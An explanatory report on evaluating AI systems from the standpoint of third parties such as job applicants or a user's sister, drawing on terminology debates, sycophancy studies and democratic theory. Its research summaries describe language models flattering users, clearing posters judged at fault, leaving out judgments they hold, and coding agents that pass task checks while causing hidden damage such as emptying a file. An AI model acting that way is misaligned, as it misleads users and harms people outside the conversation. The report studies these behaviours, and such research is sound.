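# Evaluating AI systems from the standpoint of affected third parties

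## Users, third parties and the parts of an evaluation

AI evaluation measures how an AI system performs and what effects it has. Developers evaluate a system before they release it, customers before they buy it, and regulators and academic researchers often afterwards. Most of what they record is about the system itself, such as whether its answers are correct or whether it refuses dangerous requests, or about the people who operate it, such as which of two answers they prefer. Many systems also affect people who never operate them. For example, a judge may read a software-generated estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and an employer may use software to sort job applications before a recruiter opens any. The defendant and the applicant didn't build or choose the software, and they usually have no say in what counts as the software working well. Researchers in several fields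 have studied whether they could have a say and whether that would improve evaluations, but the fields use terms that are hard to reconcile.

### Four roles and a misleading phrase

Four roles cover most cases. The developer builds the system. The deployer is an organisation, such as a city or an employer, that uses it on other people. The user operates the system or gives it instructions. A third party does none of these things but is still reached by the system's outputs. If those outputs advance or set back the person's interests, the third party is also an affected party. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) uses the reoffending software as its running example, in which the roles are easy to assign: a company develops the software, a court system deploys it, the judge uses it and the defendant is the third party.

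People can move between these roles. A recruiter who ranks job applicants may later apply for a job and be ranked by someone else. In *Addressing Adjacent Actor Privacy*, a design study of home security cameras, Pierce, Weizenegger and colleagues (2022) describe a camera's owner who becomes its target when a spouse with access to the system starts using it to spy on them.

Official texts draw the lines elsewhere. The draft of the European Union's AI Act, which *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022) examines, gave the name "user" to any person, authority or agency "using an AI system under its authority", outside personal and non-professional activity. That is the deployer: on this wording the court is the user and the judge, presumably, just works there. MIT's *AI User*, an entry in the university's repository of AI risks, puts businesses that use transcription services in one class with software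 engineers who use a coding assistant, while MIT's *Affected Stakeholder* counts advocacy groups among the affected. NIST's *Appendix A*, from the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk, comes closer. It separates end users from "affected individuals/communities", who "do not necessarily interact" with the system. (Not necessarily: so the category takes in some users as well.)

"Third-party evaluation" usually means evaluation by an outside auditor or research group, so the "third party" is the evaluator, not the people whom the system affects. NIST similarly uses "third-party entities" for providers, developers, vendors and evaluators who do work for an organisation from outside it. "Independent evaluator" is a better name for such an auditor, who is independent of the developer but need not have any connection with affected people such as defendants or applicants.

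### Usees, decision subjects and indirect stakeholders

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people and computers work together, noticed some time ago that their field, whose central word was "user", had trouble talking about people like the defendant. *Post-Userism*, a 2017 conference paper by Baumer and Brubaker, quotes an international software standard that defines a user as an individual or group that uses a product to perform a specific function and "benefits from a system during its utilization". Someone who performs no function with the system and is harmed by it meets neither part of that definition.

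Baumer and Brubaker object that designers can take account of people only by turning them into users. On social media, for example, someone who appears in a friend's photograph can untag it, comment on it or ask for its removal, but only with an account. Baumer and Brubaker trace this habit through three periods of their field, in all of which the human was seen as a user. The user was first a rational operator trying to work fast and make few errors, then a member of an organisation with a job to do, and later a person with a social and cultural life.

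The alternative, called "post-userism", is to list the positions that people can occupy in relation to a technology, user being only one, and to describe how those positions relate. The category of "absence" covers people whom neither the design process nor the software represents. The finished product doesn't have to represent them, since it can be enough for the designers to do so. The same ought to apply to evaluators. A tool that ranks applicants may never need a login for them, but its evaluation could still include them. *Post-Userist Recommender Systems* (2024) applies the idea to recommender systems and distinguishes it from merely lengthening the list of stakeholders. On this view, the relation between a creator and an audience matters in its own right, as well as the interests of each.

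*Usees* (Baumer, 2015), published two years before "post-userism", introduced a name for people on whom somebody else uses a system. "Usee" pairs with "user" as "employee" pairs with "employer". For Pierce and colleagues, a person is a usee only if somebody aims the system at them, as when the owner of a home camera deliberately watches a nanny, a child or a paying guest. They call a passer-by a bystander if the camera records them by accident. A delivery driver who stands at a video doorbell knowing that the owner may be looking is, in their terms, an incidental user.

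Even then, the line between users and third parties can be unclear. Baumer, Burrell and colleagues (2015), in *On the Importance and Implications of Studying Technology Non-Use*, report that workshop participants puzzled over Girls Around Me, an app that combined data from Foursquare and Facebook to show its user the names, photographs and relationship status of women nearby. The women were users of Foursquare or Facebook, but they did not operate the app, so for an evaluation of the app they were third parties.

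"Decision subject" is a narrower term for an affected party about whom the system helps to make a decision. The defendant and the job applicant qualify, but the nanny does not unless the camera's owner feeds the footage to software that rates her work. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) calls this person the "model subject", giving a job applicant as its example, and distinguishes them from the data subject, whose picture went into the training data. Some writers count both among the affected. *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2022), which takes up post-userism, includes among the stakeholders of face recognition the people whose photographs trained it, with or without their consent. They may well have a grievance about what went into the system, but only people reached by its outputs are third parties.

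The widest term, "indirect stakeholder", belongs to value sensitive design, which Friedman, Kahn and Borning present in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* as a way to account for human values throughout the design of a technology. Direct stakeholders interact with a system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected by the system without interacting with either. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) gives the example of young doctors who have not yet built enough of a reputation to earn a good rating on a medical service. Because the definition covers anyone the system affects, it has no obvious limit. Ajmani and colleagues point out that the owner of a for-profit prison is a stakeholder in the reoffending software, since overestimates of risk fill cells and raise the owner's income. Which of these people have a claim to be counted is a separate question.

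The terms roughly nest. A decision subject is a usee, and a usee is usually an indirect stakeholder, but many indirect stakeholders, such as the young doctors, aren't usees because nobody has aimed a system at them. Value sensitive design classifies people by whether they interact with the system, so an applicant who types a CV into an employer's web form is arguably a direct stakeholder. Yet the applicant gives the ranking software no instructions and can't change what it does with the form. Control is the better test for an evaluation, and by that test the applicant is a third party. The effects on indirect stakeholders can also be severe. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which "primary" stakeholders are those who feel the effects directly, so a defendant facing a longer sentence is an indirect stakeholder in value sensitive design but a primary one in that scheme.

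### How an output reaches a third party

An AI system affects a third party most plainly when someone uses it to make a decision about that person. For example, software scores a defendant, a judge considers the score when sentencing, and the defendant serves the sentence. There is usually a record of the score, the date and the outcome, and an evaluator with access to it can look for errors.

An output can also depict or describe someone. Baumer and Brubaker cite Latanya Sweeney's research on the advertisements that appear when somebody searches for a personal name. Searches for stereotypically African-American names were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record than searches for stereotypically white names. The advertiser and the person searching can both be considered users, but the person who bears the name can't, and may never see the page. Because the offending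 material is in the output itself, an evaluator can find it by searching a list of names, without needing a court file. But the evaluator won't find the resulting harm there, such as a lost job offer.

The remaining way an AI system can affect a third party is through somebody else's action. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a physician who takes clinical notes with the help of a language model, an AI system that produces text. The patient does not use the model. Suppose the draft leaves out a drug allergy and the physician signs it. The text reads well, but the patient is harmed weeks later, when a colleague relies on the notes to prescribe that drug. The harm to the patient would be the same if an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out steps itself, ordered the prescription.

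An evaluator who studies only outputs will miss most of this. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a Google DeepMind study, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue that tests of what a system can produce give early warning, but whether harm follows depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in what circumstances. The routes to harm also overlap. When an employer sees the arrest-record advertisement and drops the candidate, a description of the candidate leads to an action against them.

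### Who supplies which part

In what Weidinger and colleagues call "directed" evaluation, evaluators choose a target, such as a risk of harm, turn it into something observable, measure that, and judge the result against a baseline of what is good, fair or safe enough. (They also describe exploratory evaluation, open-ended probing that may lead to new questions for directed tests.) This report divides an evaluation further, into five parts. The object is what is being evaluated, a particular version of a system in a particular setting. The criterion is a statement, made before anyone chooses a measure, of what would make the object acceptable or better. The indicator is the observable quantity that stands for the criterion. The threshold is the value of the indicator at which the verdict changes, and the verdict is the conclusion, for instance to buy the system or to withdraw it.

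Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain is considering buying it to fill warehouse jobs. The chain's recruiters would read only the 40 applications the tool ranks highest. To show that the tool works, the company tries it on 400 old applications from which recruiters had already picked 40 by hand.

| Part | In the example | Who normally supplies it |
|---|---|---|
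| Object | The current version of the tool, ranking warehouse applications | The developer, sometimes with the deployer |
| Criterion | The tool should put forward the people whom recruiters would have picked | The developer, with an eye to what deployers want |
| Indicator | The share of the recruiters' 40 picks that also appear in the tool's top 40 | The developer |
| Threshold | 80 per cent | The developer or the deployer |
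| Verdict | 33 of 40, or 82.5 per cent: buy | The deployer |

The recruiters, who are the users, supply the old picks, so their habits become the standard of correctness even though nobody asked them to state one. The applicants supply 400 applications and nothing in the right-hand column. An independent evaluator who repeats the test can confirm the figure of 33 but changes nothing else. Weidinger and colleagues write that "evaluation is never neutral" because somebody has to decide what to evaluate, how to measure it and which results count as good. In the example, all of those decisions are made before anyone runs the tool.

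### Measuring applicants and asking them

Suppose the company adds a test for harm to applicants. The old batch of 400 people had 250 men and 150 women, and the tool's top 40 contains 27 of the men and 13 of the women. That is 10.8 per cent of the men and 8.7 per cent of the women, so the women's rate is about 0.80 of the men's. The tool just passes if the threshold is 0.8 but fails if it is 0.9.

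The test is useful because it can expose a harm that the shortlist figure does not show, without any applicant having to attend a meeting. But someone other than the applicants decided that the harm to look for was a difference between the sexes, that a ratio of selection rates was the right measure of it, and that 0.8 was close enough to equal.

Suppose instead that the company asks applicants what would make a ranking tool good. One of them, a woman who spent two years out of work caring for her father, might answer that a tool is acceptable only if people ranked near the bottom can find out why and can have a human read their application before the job is filled. Her answer is a criterion, and it would still be hers if an independent evaluator did all the measuring. It requires a different indicator, perhaps the share of challenged rankings that a recruiter reviews in time. The company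 can't calculate that share from the 400 old applications, because none of those applicants had a ranking to challenge.

An evaluation can involve applicants without being done from their standpoint. If the company sends applicants a questionnaire asking them to rate the tool's fairness from one to five, the applicants supply data, but the company has decided to measure fairness ratings and what average is good enough. Or applicants might write the criterion, and the supermarket chain might then set the threshold so low that the tool could hardly fail, for example by requiring only one challenge in twenty to be reread on time.

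Evaluators can't get criteria by imagining them, either. Ajmani and colleagues recommend thought experiments for clarifying concepts but reject them as a replacement for interviews, because researchers can't learn what people think by guessing. That limit also applies to the woman with the two-year gap, who is fictional. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) recruited 24 participants through a job agency and an apartment complex where mainly retirees live. They presented each participant with either an employment prediction algorithm or a health wristband for elderly care. Participants could question a researcher before deciding whether anyone should adopt the system. Those who saw high risks wanted to know the intentions behind the deployment, while those who saw low risks asked more about how the system operated.

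The study examined explanations rather than evaluation, and a decision made in an interview is not binding. Still, tests of shortlist overlap or selection rates do not address questions about the deployer's intentions, and running them more carefully would not change that. An evaluator can measure harm to third parties accurately without letting them say what counts as harm or success.

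## What evaluation by users and developers leaves out

Developers often show people two replies from a language model and ask which is better. They use the answers to compare models and to train them, which is called preference training. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to read his sister's diary. He can say which of two replies he prefers, but his sister can't, even though the reply he gets may affect whether he apologises to her.

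### The argument from ratings

The case against relying on such ratings has four premises:

1. A rating records how good an output seems to the person who gives it, and that person judges mostly by their own interests.
2. Outputs also affect people who give no ratings.
3. What suits the first person sometimes harms the others.
4. Developers adjust their systems to raise the ratings.

It follows that a system can improve on paper while doing more harm to third parties.

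The argument shows only that this can happen, not how often it does, and it assumes that nobody measures the harm separately. The brother may love his sister and mark down a reply that treats her unfairly. His rating then reflects some of her interests, though only those he knows and cares about. He may also misjudge his own interests and prefer flattery that makes her trust him less. The argument holds in both cases because it requires only that his ratings leave out some of what matters to her.

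A toy example shows how giving even a little weight to a third party can change which reply an evaluator prefers. Reply A tells the brother that he was only looking out for his sister, and he rates it 6. Reply B tells him that he owes her an apology, and he rates it 5.5. Reply A leaves the sister 4 points worse off on the same scale, because she gets no apology, while reply B does her no harm. An evaluator who looks only at the brother's ratings picks A. If the evaluator instead gives the sister's loss a weight of *w* relative to his gain, A scores 6 − 4*w* and B still scores 5.5. B then wins whenever *w* is above 0.125, meaning that the evaluator counts a point of harm to the sister as more than an eighth of a point of benefit to her brother.

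Suppose the chatbot gave reply B in 100 conversations like this one, and after an update it gives reply A in 30 of the next 100. The brothers' average rating rises from 5.5 to 5.65, while the sisters lose 120 points in total. The developer sees a modest improvement because it has collected only the brothers' ratings.

This example uses numbers that favour the sister. If her loss from reply A were 0.4 instead of 4, B would win only with a weight above 1.25, which means counting her interests for more than her brother's. Relying on user ratings therefore does little damage where users gain a lot and other people lose a little. The 4 is also an assumption. The 6 and the 5.5 come from ratings, but somebody has to estimate the sister's loss and put it on the same scale as her brother's gain. Some losses also deserve no weight, such as the income a parking company loses when a good answer helps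 a user contest an unfair fine.

Philosophers who write about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as they should, have begun to consider parties beyond the user and the AI system. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) summarises a 2025 account by Gabriel and Keeling that also includes the developer and society. Gabriel and Keeling analyse each pair of parties and identify several ways alignment can fail, such as a system advancing the developer's interests at the user's expense. In the diary case, the user is content and the developer has a better score. The sister presumably belongs under "society", but the category fits her poorly, because society as a whole loses almost nothing if one brother fails to apologise. An evaluator who checked for harm to users and to society could still miss the harm to her.

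### Evidence from advice about conflicts

The most direct evidence comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., October 2025) reports tests of 11 models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and seven downloadable models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen.

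One of their three datasets closely resembles the diary case. It consists of 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case. The models had to answer with only a verdict, and on average they cleared the poster 51% of the time.

The other two datasets allowed longer answers, and for both, Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that explicitly took a side. On 6,560 statements that mention doing something harmful, such as lying about having sent some documents, the models' average endorsement rate was 47%. The median model took a side on just 1,432 of these statements, so the endorsement rate across all replies would be much lower. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models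 endorsed it far more often.

They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants to test how sycophantic replies affect people. In the first, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either took the poster's side or said the poster was wrong. In the second, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment in the journal version, published in *Science* under the same title, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. The table compares participants who got sycophantic replies with those who got disapproving ones.

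| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply supposedly from a person or from an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Willingness to repair meant that participants agreed they should apologise, do something to make things better or change their own behaviour. These effects did not differ significantly when the reply had a friendlier tone or when participants believed a human had written it. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

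Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to come back for similar advice. As in the toy case, people rated the replies that left them less willing to make amends more highly. Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be part of the explanation.

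It is harder to say how much this harms the other person. In the live chats, the researchers fixed both chatbots' opinions before they received any account of the conflict, so neither was even-handed, and the 10% is the gap between participants who heard that they were right and those who heard that they were wrong. Some of those who heard that they were wrong may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues had trouble finding a neutral middle because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The experiments also recorded only what people said they would do, not whether they did it.

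Nobody asked the other people in these conflicts, such as the sister, the flatmate or the mother-in-law, whether they felt wronged, or whether they wanted an apology or would rather have been left alone. For the 2,000 posts, Cheng and colleagues used the forum's top comment in place of the other person's view, but the commenters had read only the poster's side. The researchers also checked that their results held up against the judgments of paid online workers, but those workers weren't party to the conflicts either. The study is good evidence that users' ratings reward replies that make them less conciliatory. It doesn't show that the other person ends up worse off, though that is a reasonable inference.

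### Newer models and the role of training

All of these models have since had successors. In November 2026, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a related benchmark. One of its measures pairs a forum post whose author readers judged not to be at fault with a retelling of the same conflict from the side of the person at fault. A model fails if it clears both narrators. Unlike a comparison of single verdicts with the forum's, this measure can identify a failure without anyone knowing who was really to blame. If the brother and the sister both consulted a model that failed in this way, it would tell each of them that they had done nothing wrong.

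DeepSeek's model failed 82.3% of the pairs when Klem and Peters reached it through the programming interface that developers and researchers use, but only 43.0% on the chat page that the public uses. ChatGPT failed 24.2 percentage points more often on its chat page than through the programming interface. Across all four of the benchmark's measures, three of the four models were more sycophantic on the chat page. Some of those measures count softened criticism, which may just be politeness, so the rates should not be compared with the earlier 51% to infer a trend. They do show that the problem has persisted beyond the models of 2025, and that an evaluator who tests through the programming interface, as most sycophancy researchers do, may be testing something other than the chatbot whose advice reaches the sister.

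Models may be able to recognize a third party's side of a conflict even when their replies omit it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares independent assessments of forum posts by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the models' replies to the people who wrote the posts. Models that had judged the user to be in the wrong often left that judgment out of their replies.

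Ratings may not have made the models sycophantic. Researchers commonly attribute sycophancy to preference training, since people prefer agreeable answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on three small models whose developers had published a copy from every stage of training. On the same family of measures that Klem and Peters used, the models scored 41 to 53% after the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and 75 to 84% after the next, in which it learns from examples of good answers. Preference training then changed the scores by at most about 4 points in either direction. Across three different sycophancy benchmarks, it raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

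Large commercial models may differ, because their developers can collect far more feedback from users. Still, the result weakens the premise that developers make systems worse for outsiders by optimizing for user ratings. It gives less support to using ratings for evaluation. If a model has learned to side with users from examples that its developer chose, users will still rate it highly, so their ratings won't reveal the problem.

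### How much evaluation covers people who are not users

A developer could find the problem with a separate test, so it matters what other tests there are. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released their models, and 248 later sources, most of them from independent evaluators. They looked for seven kinds of impact:

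- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content such as hate speech
- unequal performance across groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content

Most of these harms can affect people who never use the model. For example, someone can be the target of a hateful message, or have their address memorised by the model, without having an account.

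Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Independent evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only developers can report authoritatively on matters such as where their data comes from and how moderators are treated, and interviews suggested that developers give these disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators require them.

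Reuel and colleagues counted only evaluations of a model's own properties, which a developer can often test before anyone uses the model, and excluded effects on people and society. Their survey would include a test of whether a model associates nurses with women, but not a study of whether a hospital rejected a male applicant because of that association. The survey therefore shows that tests relevant to outsiders exist and that developers report too few of them, but it can't show how often anyone studies the resulting effects on third parties.

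*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in academic work up to early 2024. The paper collected 791 measures of whether AI systems live up to ethical principles, drawn from 257 papers. Some 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% its outputs, with some overlap, and many had little connection to where people experience harm. Nearly half concerned fairness, like the comparison of men's and women's selection rates in the hiring example. The paper defines self-reported measures as those that rely on users' subjective responses, which leaves no obvious place for a rejected applicant's opinion of the software in that category.

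Chatbots pose a further difficulty, partly because developers build them around one person, as *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes in a review of 58 studies published up to September 2026. The standard format for a conversation has a single role for human input, "user", and preference training usually reduces people's feedback to one overall score. But other people are involved too. They may be in the room when a device is listening, or appear in the messages and files that the user shares. If the brother pastes in an angry text from his sister, her words can reach the model as part of his input.

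Chen and colleagues call people in her position "non-users" and ask what can go wrong for them and for people who share an assistant. An assistant may draw sensitive conclusions about a non-user or mistake her words for the user's own. They included only studies that offered support for at least one such risk, so the number 58 doesn't measure how common these harms are or how many evaluations look for them. But the single-user design makes it likely that an evaluator who scores conversations will score them from the user's standpoint.

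*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), explicitly sets out to measure the impact of AI models on "the individuals who use them". It has 809 metrics, drawn from 26 benchmarks. One AI model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the model under test, and another judges whether the tested model did something beneficial or avoided something harmful. Ten leading models showed the beneficial behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%.

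ImpactBench's metrics cover the user's relationships, so it might well penalise a reply that talked the brother out of apologising, but it would do so because estrangement is bad for him. If he would be happier never speaking to his sister again, a measure of his wellbeing would favour the reply that suits him, even if a different reply would be better for her. ImpactBench is unusually open in that experts and affected communities can submit their own metrics. However, each submission needs a justification such as peer-reviewed research or empirical findings, which a psychologist can provide more easily than the sister can.

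### What developers and experts already do for outsiders

The toy case is unfair to developers in one way, because it gives them only ratings to look at. In practice, developers also train models to refuse help with weapons, fraud and harassment. Those refusals mostly protect people other than the user making the request, and these people don't have to sit on an evaluation panel to be protected. Testing for hate speech or leaked addresses protects outsiders too. Some developers also write a "constitution" for a model, a set of principles that guides its training, and it can include duties to third parties.

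Safety rules work best against harms that are serious and easy to recognise. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues observe in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) that constitutions have tended to put safety guardrails first and haven't been enough to stop models from siding with users in personal conflicts. No filter would block a question about a sister's diary, for example, because the request isn't dangerous and each possible answer looks harmless.

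Experts can also write tests for less obvious harms, and the tests don't have to come from anyone who has suffered them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARM-BENCH*, built a benchmark of 150 tasks for coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer. Each task has one automatic test for whether the agent did the job and another for whether it caused a particular kind of damage on the way. Leading agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did the job 95% of the time on average, but they did it without the damage only 37% of the time. In most of the other cases a user who checked only the job would have gone away satisfied. (The 37% doesn't describe ordinary use, because a task qualified for the benchmark only if an agent had already caused the damage while doing it.)

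AI models wrote these damage tests and other AI models graded their quality, so the benchmark is a strong example of criteria set without input from injured parties. It is a weaker example of protecting third parties, because the person harmed in the case that Chen and colleagues work through is the user. The user asks an agent for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and won't add them twice if it is run again. The agent manages this by emptying the first file. Other kinds of damage that they mention, such as weakened access controls, could expose somebody else's data on a shared machine. But they also judged each test by whether a program could check for the damage offline, which works for an emptied file but excludes any harm that an evaluator could discover only by asking the person who suffered it.

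Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closer to accounting for the sister. They had a model list the people other than the user whom a request might affect and keep the three most relevant. For a researcher who wanted AI to write conference reviews, it kept the papers' authors, the organiser responsible for the reviews and the researcher's partner. The model then wrote ten possible replies and simulated whether the user and each of these people would accept or veto each reply. They then trained the model to prefer replies that everyone accepted to replies that anyone vetoed. In the toy case, a veto from the simulated sister would eliminate reply A without anyone having to decide what weight she deserves.

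On posts where the forum had blamed the poster, training reduced the rate at which models cleared the poster from 75.0% to 34.1%. On paired accounts of the same conflict, the rate of clearing both narrators fell from 62.9% to 26.6%. The trained model also found fault with more posters whom the forum had cleared. This is a very good reply to the argument from ratings, since it reduces the harm with no new human data. But the stakeholders' views are the model's own guesses, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge may reflect stereotypes and cultural biases. Success was again measured against Reddit's verdicts, so the score will not show the problem if the model and the forum are wrong in the same way about what sisters object to.

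Some people would defend reply A on the different ground that an assistant ought to be on its user's side. A lawyer isn't neutral between a client and the client's opponent, and Lange argues that a developer whose assistant invites people to rely on it owes them loyalty, among other duties. But loyalty is different from pleasing someone. Lange thinks that tuning an assistant for satisfaction or engagement can put a developer in conflict with that duty, and a loyal adviser might well tell the brother to apologise. Lawyers also work under rules that protect the other side, such as the rule against lying to a court. Anyone who defends assistants that favour their users still has to say what the equivalent rules would be.

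The opposing case shows that third parties can be protected without taking part. Developers can test for harm to them and train against it, and a good family mediator could probably improve on the forum's verdicts without meeting the sister. Whether people in her position know things that the mediator doesn't is a separate question. But these methods don't include her own account of how reply A harms her, which the toy case took for granted. The forum's verdicts and the simulated stakeholders' responses were guesses at that harm, and both focused on whether the brother was in the wrong. The sister might care more about whether the chatbot now has a record of what she wrote in her diary, and comparing verdicts would not reveal that concern.

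## Who counts as affected, and what counts as harm

Other third parties besides the diary's owner have a stake in what the chatbot tells her brother. Their mother may want the quarrel to end, and his flatmate has to listen to him talk about it. An evaluator who wants criteria from affected parties has to decide which of these people to ask and which of their complaints to treat as harm. Political theorists have argued for decades about whom to include in a decision, usually with states and voters in mind.

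### From having a stake to having a say

The all-affected principle is that people should be able to influence decisions that affect their interests. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace it to a maxim in Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." They note that many credit the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied it to governments.

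Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, gives two reasons to accept the principle. Decision-makers may neglect people who have no influence over them, and influence over what happens to oneself is part of being autonomous. Both reasons apply to companies and charities as well as parliaments, so Fung extends the principle to all organisations. He doesn't extend it to private life, because of an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If four men propose to a woman, her answer affects all of them deeply, but that doesn't entitle them to vote on whom she marries. In Fung's version, people should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions "regularly or deeply" affect their important interests. The brother therefore doesn't owe his sister a vote on whether he apologises, but the chatbot's developer may owe her some influence over its decisions.

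Fung uses "influence" broadly and illustrates it with wages. Workers can bargain with their employer or vote for politicians who raise the minimum wage. They also have influence without doing anything if welfare benefits are generous enough that they could afford to quit, or if local norms discourage low pay. Any one of these can satisfy the all-affected principle. A job applicant might have enough influence over a ranking tool through a law on hiring software, without ever meeting an evaluator. So even on Fung's sympathetic reading, the principle doesn't give the applicant a right to supply evaluation criteria, which is only one form of influence.

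Fung's best argument for direct influence comes from workplace discrimination. US civil-rights laws worked fairly well against employers who openly excluded women and people of colour. They did much less about less visible barriers in informal networks, mentoring and appraisals. Groups of employees and managers who examined their own workplaces often had more success with these. If a ranking tool's harms are similarly hard to specify in advance, a law may not be enough.

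Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, doubts that having interests at stake is enough to give someone a right to take part. One of his examples closely resembles the hiring tool. A selection committee should consider job candidates impartially, but nobody thinks the candidates should sit on it. They can demand due consideration, which other people can give them. Miller adds that a minority who do get a seat may lose the vote or harden the majority against them.

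The selection committee example shows that people shouldn't judge their own case, but it's less clear that this rules out supplying criteria. An applicant who wants a human to reread challenged rankings isn't choosing herself for the job, and her rivals would benefit from the same rule. But she could also propose requiring the tool to count two years of caring for a parent as work experience, which might well move her up the list. Miller's objection gets stronger as a criterion comes closer to determining who is selected.

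Where people do have a right to take part, Miller thinks the "all-subjected" principle usually explains it better. This principle holds that people bound by a body's decisions should have a say in them, as protection against domination. The defendant qualifies because a court can imprison him. The job applicant probably doesn't, unless so many employers use the same tool that she can't avoid it. Miller admits the principle is sometimes too narrow. For example, a residents' association that plants trees coerces nobody, but the residents should surely have a say.

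*Defining the demos* proposes limiting what a group may do to outsiders instead of giving them a vote. A developer's rule against helping with fraud works in roughly this way. Fung and Gray also describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a "tripwire". If a system damages the important interests of someone who has no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, though the remedy may turn out to be a legal right or a better test. Miller's objections do not undermine this use, and it is the easiest for an evaluator to defend.

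### Who decides who is affected

Choosing whom to list as affected is already an important decision. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem. A group can't vote on its own membership until it has settled who may vote, and handing the decision to another group raises the same question about that group. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* gives the example of Stockholm's referendum on congestion charges, in which only city residents could vote, although many people commuted from the suburbs. A prior referendum on including the suburbs would have required deciding whether suburban residents could vote in it. Similarly, an evaluator who asks applicants whom else to consult has already assumed that applicants are the people to ask.

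Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues against avoiding the regress by including everyone the decision actually affects, because nobody can know who they are until after the decision. The ranking tool affects all of the supermarket chain's warehouse applicants if the chain buys it and none of them otherwise, so the result of the evaluation would determine who should have taken part in it.

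Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, would include everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". He accepts that this means nearly everyone in the world on nearly every issue. He thinks including too many people does no harm, because those with no stake will vote at random and not affect the result.

This is a poor model for evaluations, though it may work for elections. People with no stake in a ranking tool would take up time and places that applicants could have used, and they wouldn't propose random criteria that cancel out. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* defends Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but concludes that under this reading the principle can't draw boundaries, which was its original purpose.

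Fung thinks Goodin dismisses the "actually affected" standard too quickly, and *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) also defends it. Fung imagines two neighbouring towns whose decisions affect only their own residents. If one town starts building power plants that send toxins over the border, people in the other gain a claim to influence its decisions. Who has a say changes as the effects change, though with a delay.

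Because of that delay, the first people an AI system harms have no say beforehand. But an evaluator can combine the two approaches by including, before release, people whom the proposed use would probably affect, such as likely applicants to the chain's warehouses, and later correcting the list from records of whom it did affect. This doesn't lead to a worldwide electorate, because the evaluation covers only the chain's use of one tool.

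Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, suggests looking at how frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain people's interactions are. He argues that states once had reason to define electorates by territory because neighbours usually interacted in these ways, but that distance is no longer a good guide. Evaluators who rely on convenient proxies, such as who has complained, can be misled in the same way.

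Someone must still judge which effects are probable, so the regress remains. Arrhenius makes it less alarming by separating an ideal from the practical methods for approaching it. An evaluator can hold the ideal that everyone relevantly affected should have a say, and compare procedures by how close they come. A developer's first list of affected people isn't worthless merely because a developer wrote it, but people whom it omits need a way to challenge it. Fung imagines courts and citizens' juries hearing such challenges, though he calls a full system of them fanciful for now. (Even a good list doesn't ensure that the people who take part resemble everyone on it.)

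### Setbacks, baselines and wrongs

A common definition of harm, associated with the philosopher Joel Feinberg, is a setback to people's interests, such as their health, income, liberty or reputation. A setback has to be measured against some point of comparison. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes the most widely accepted one: an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it.

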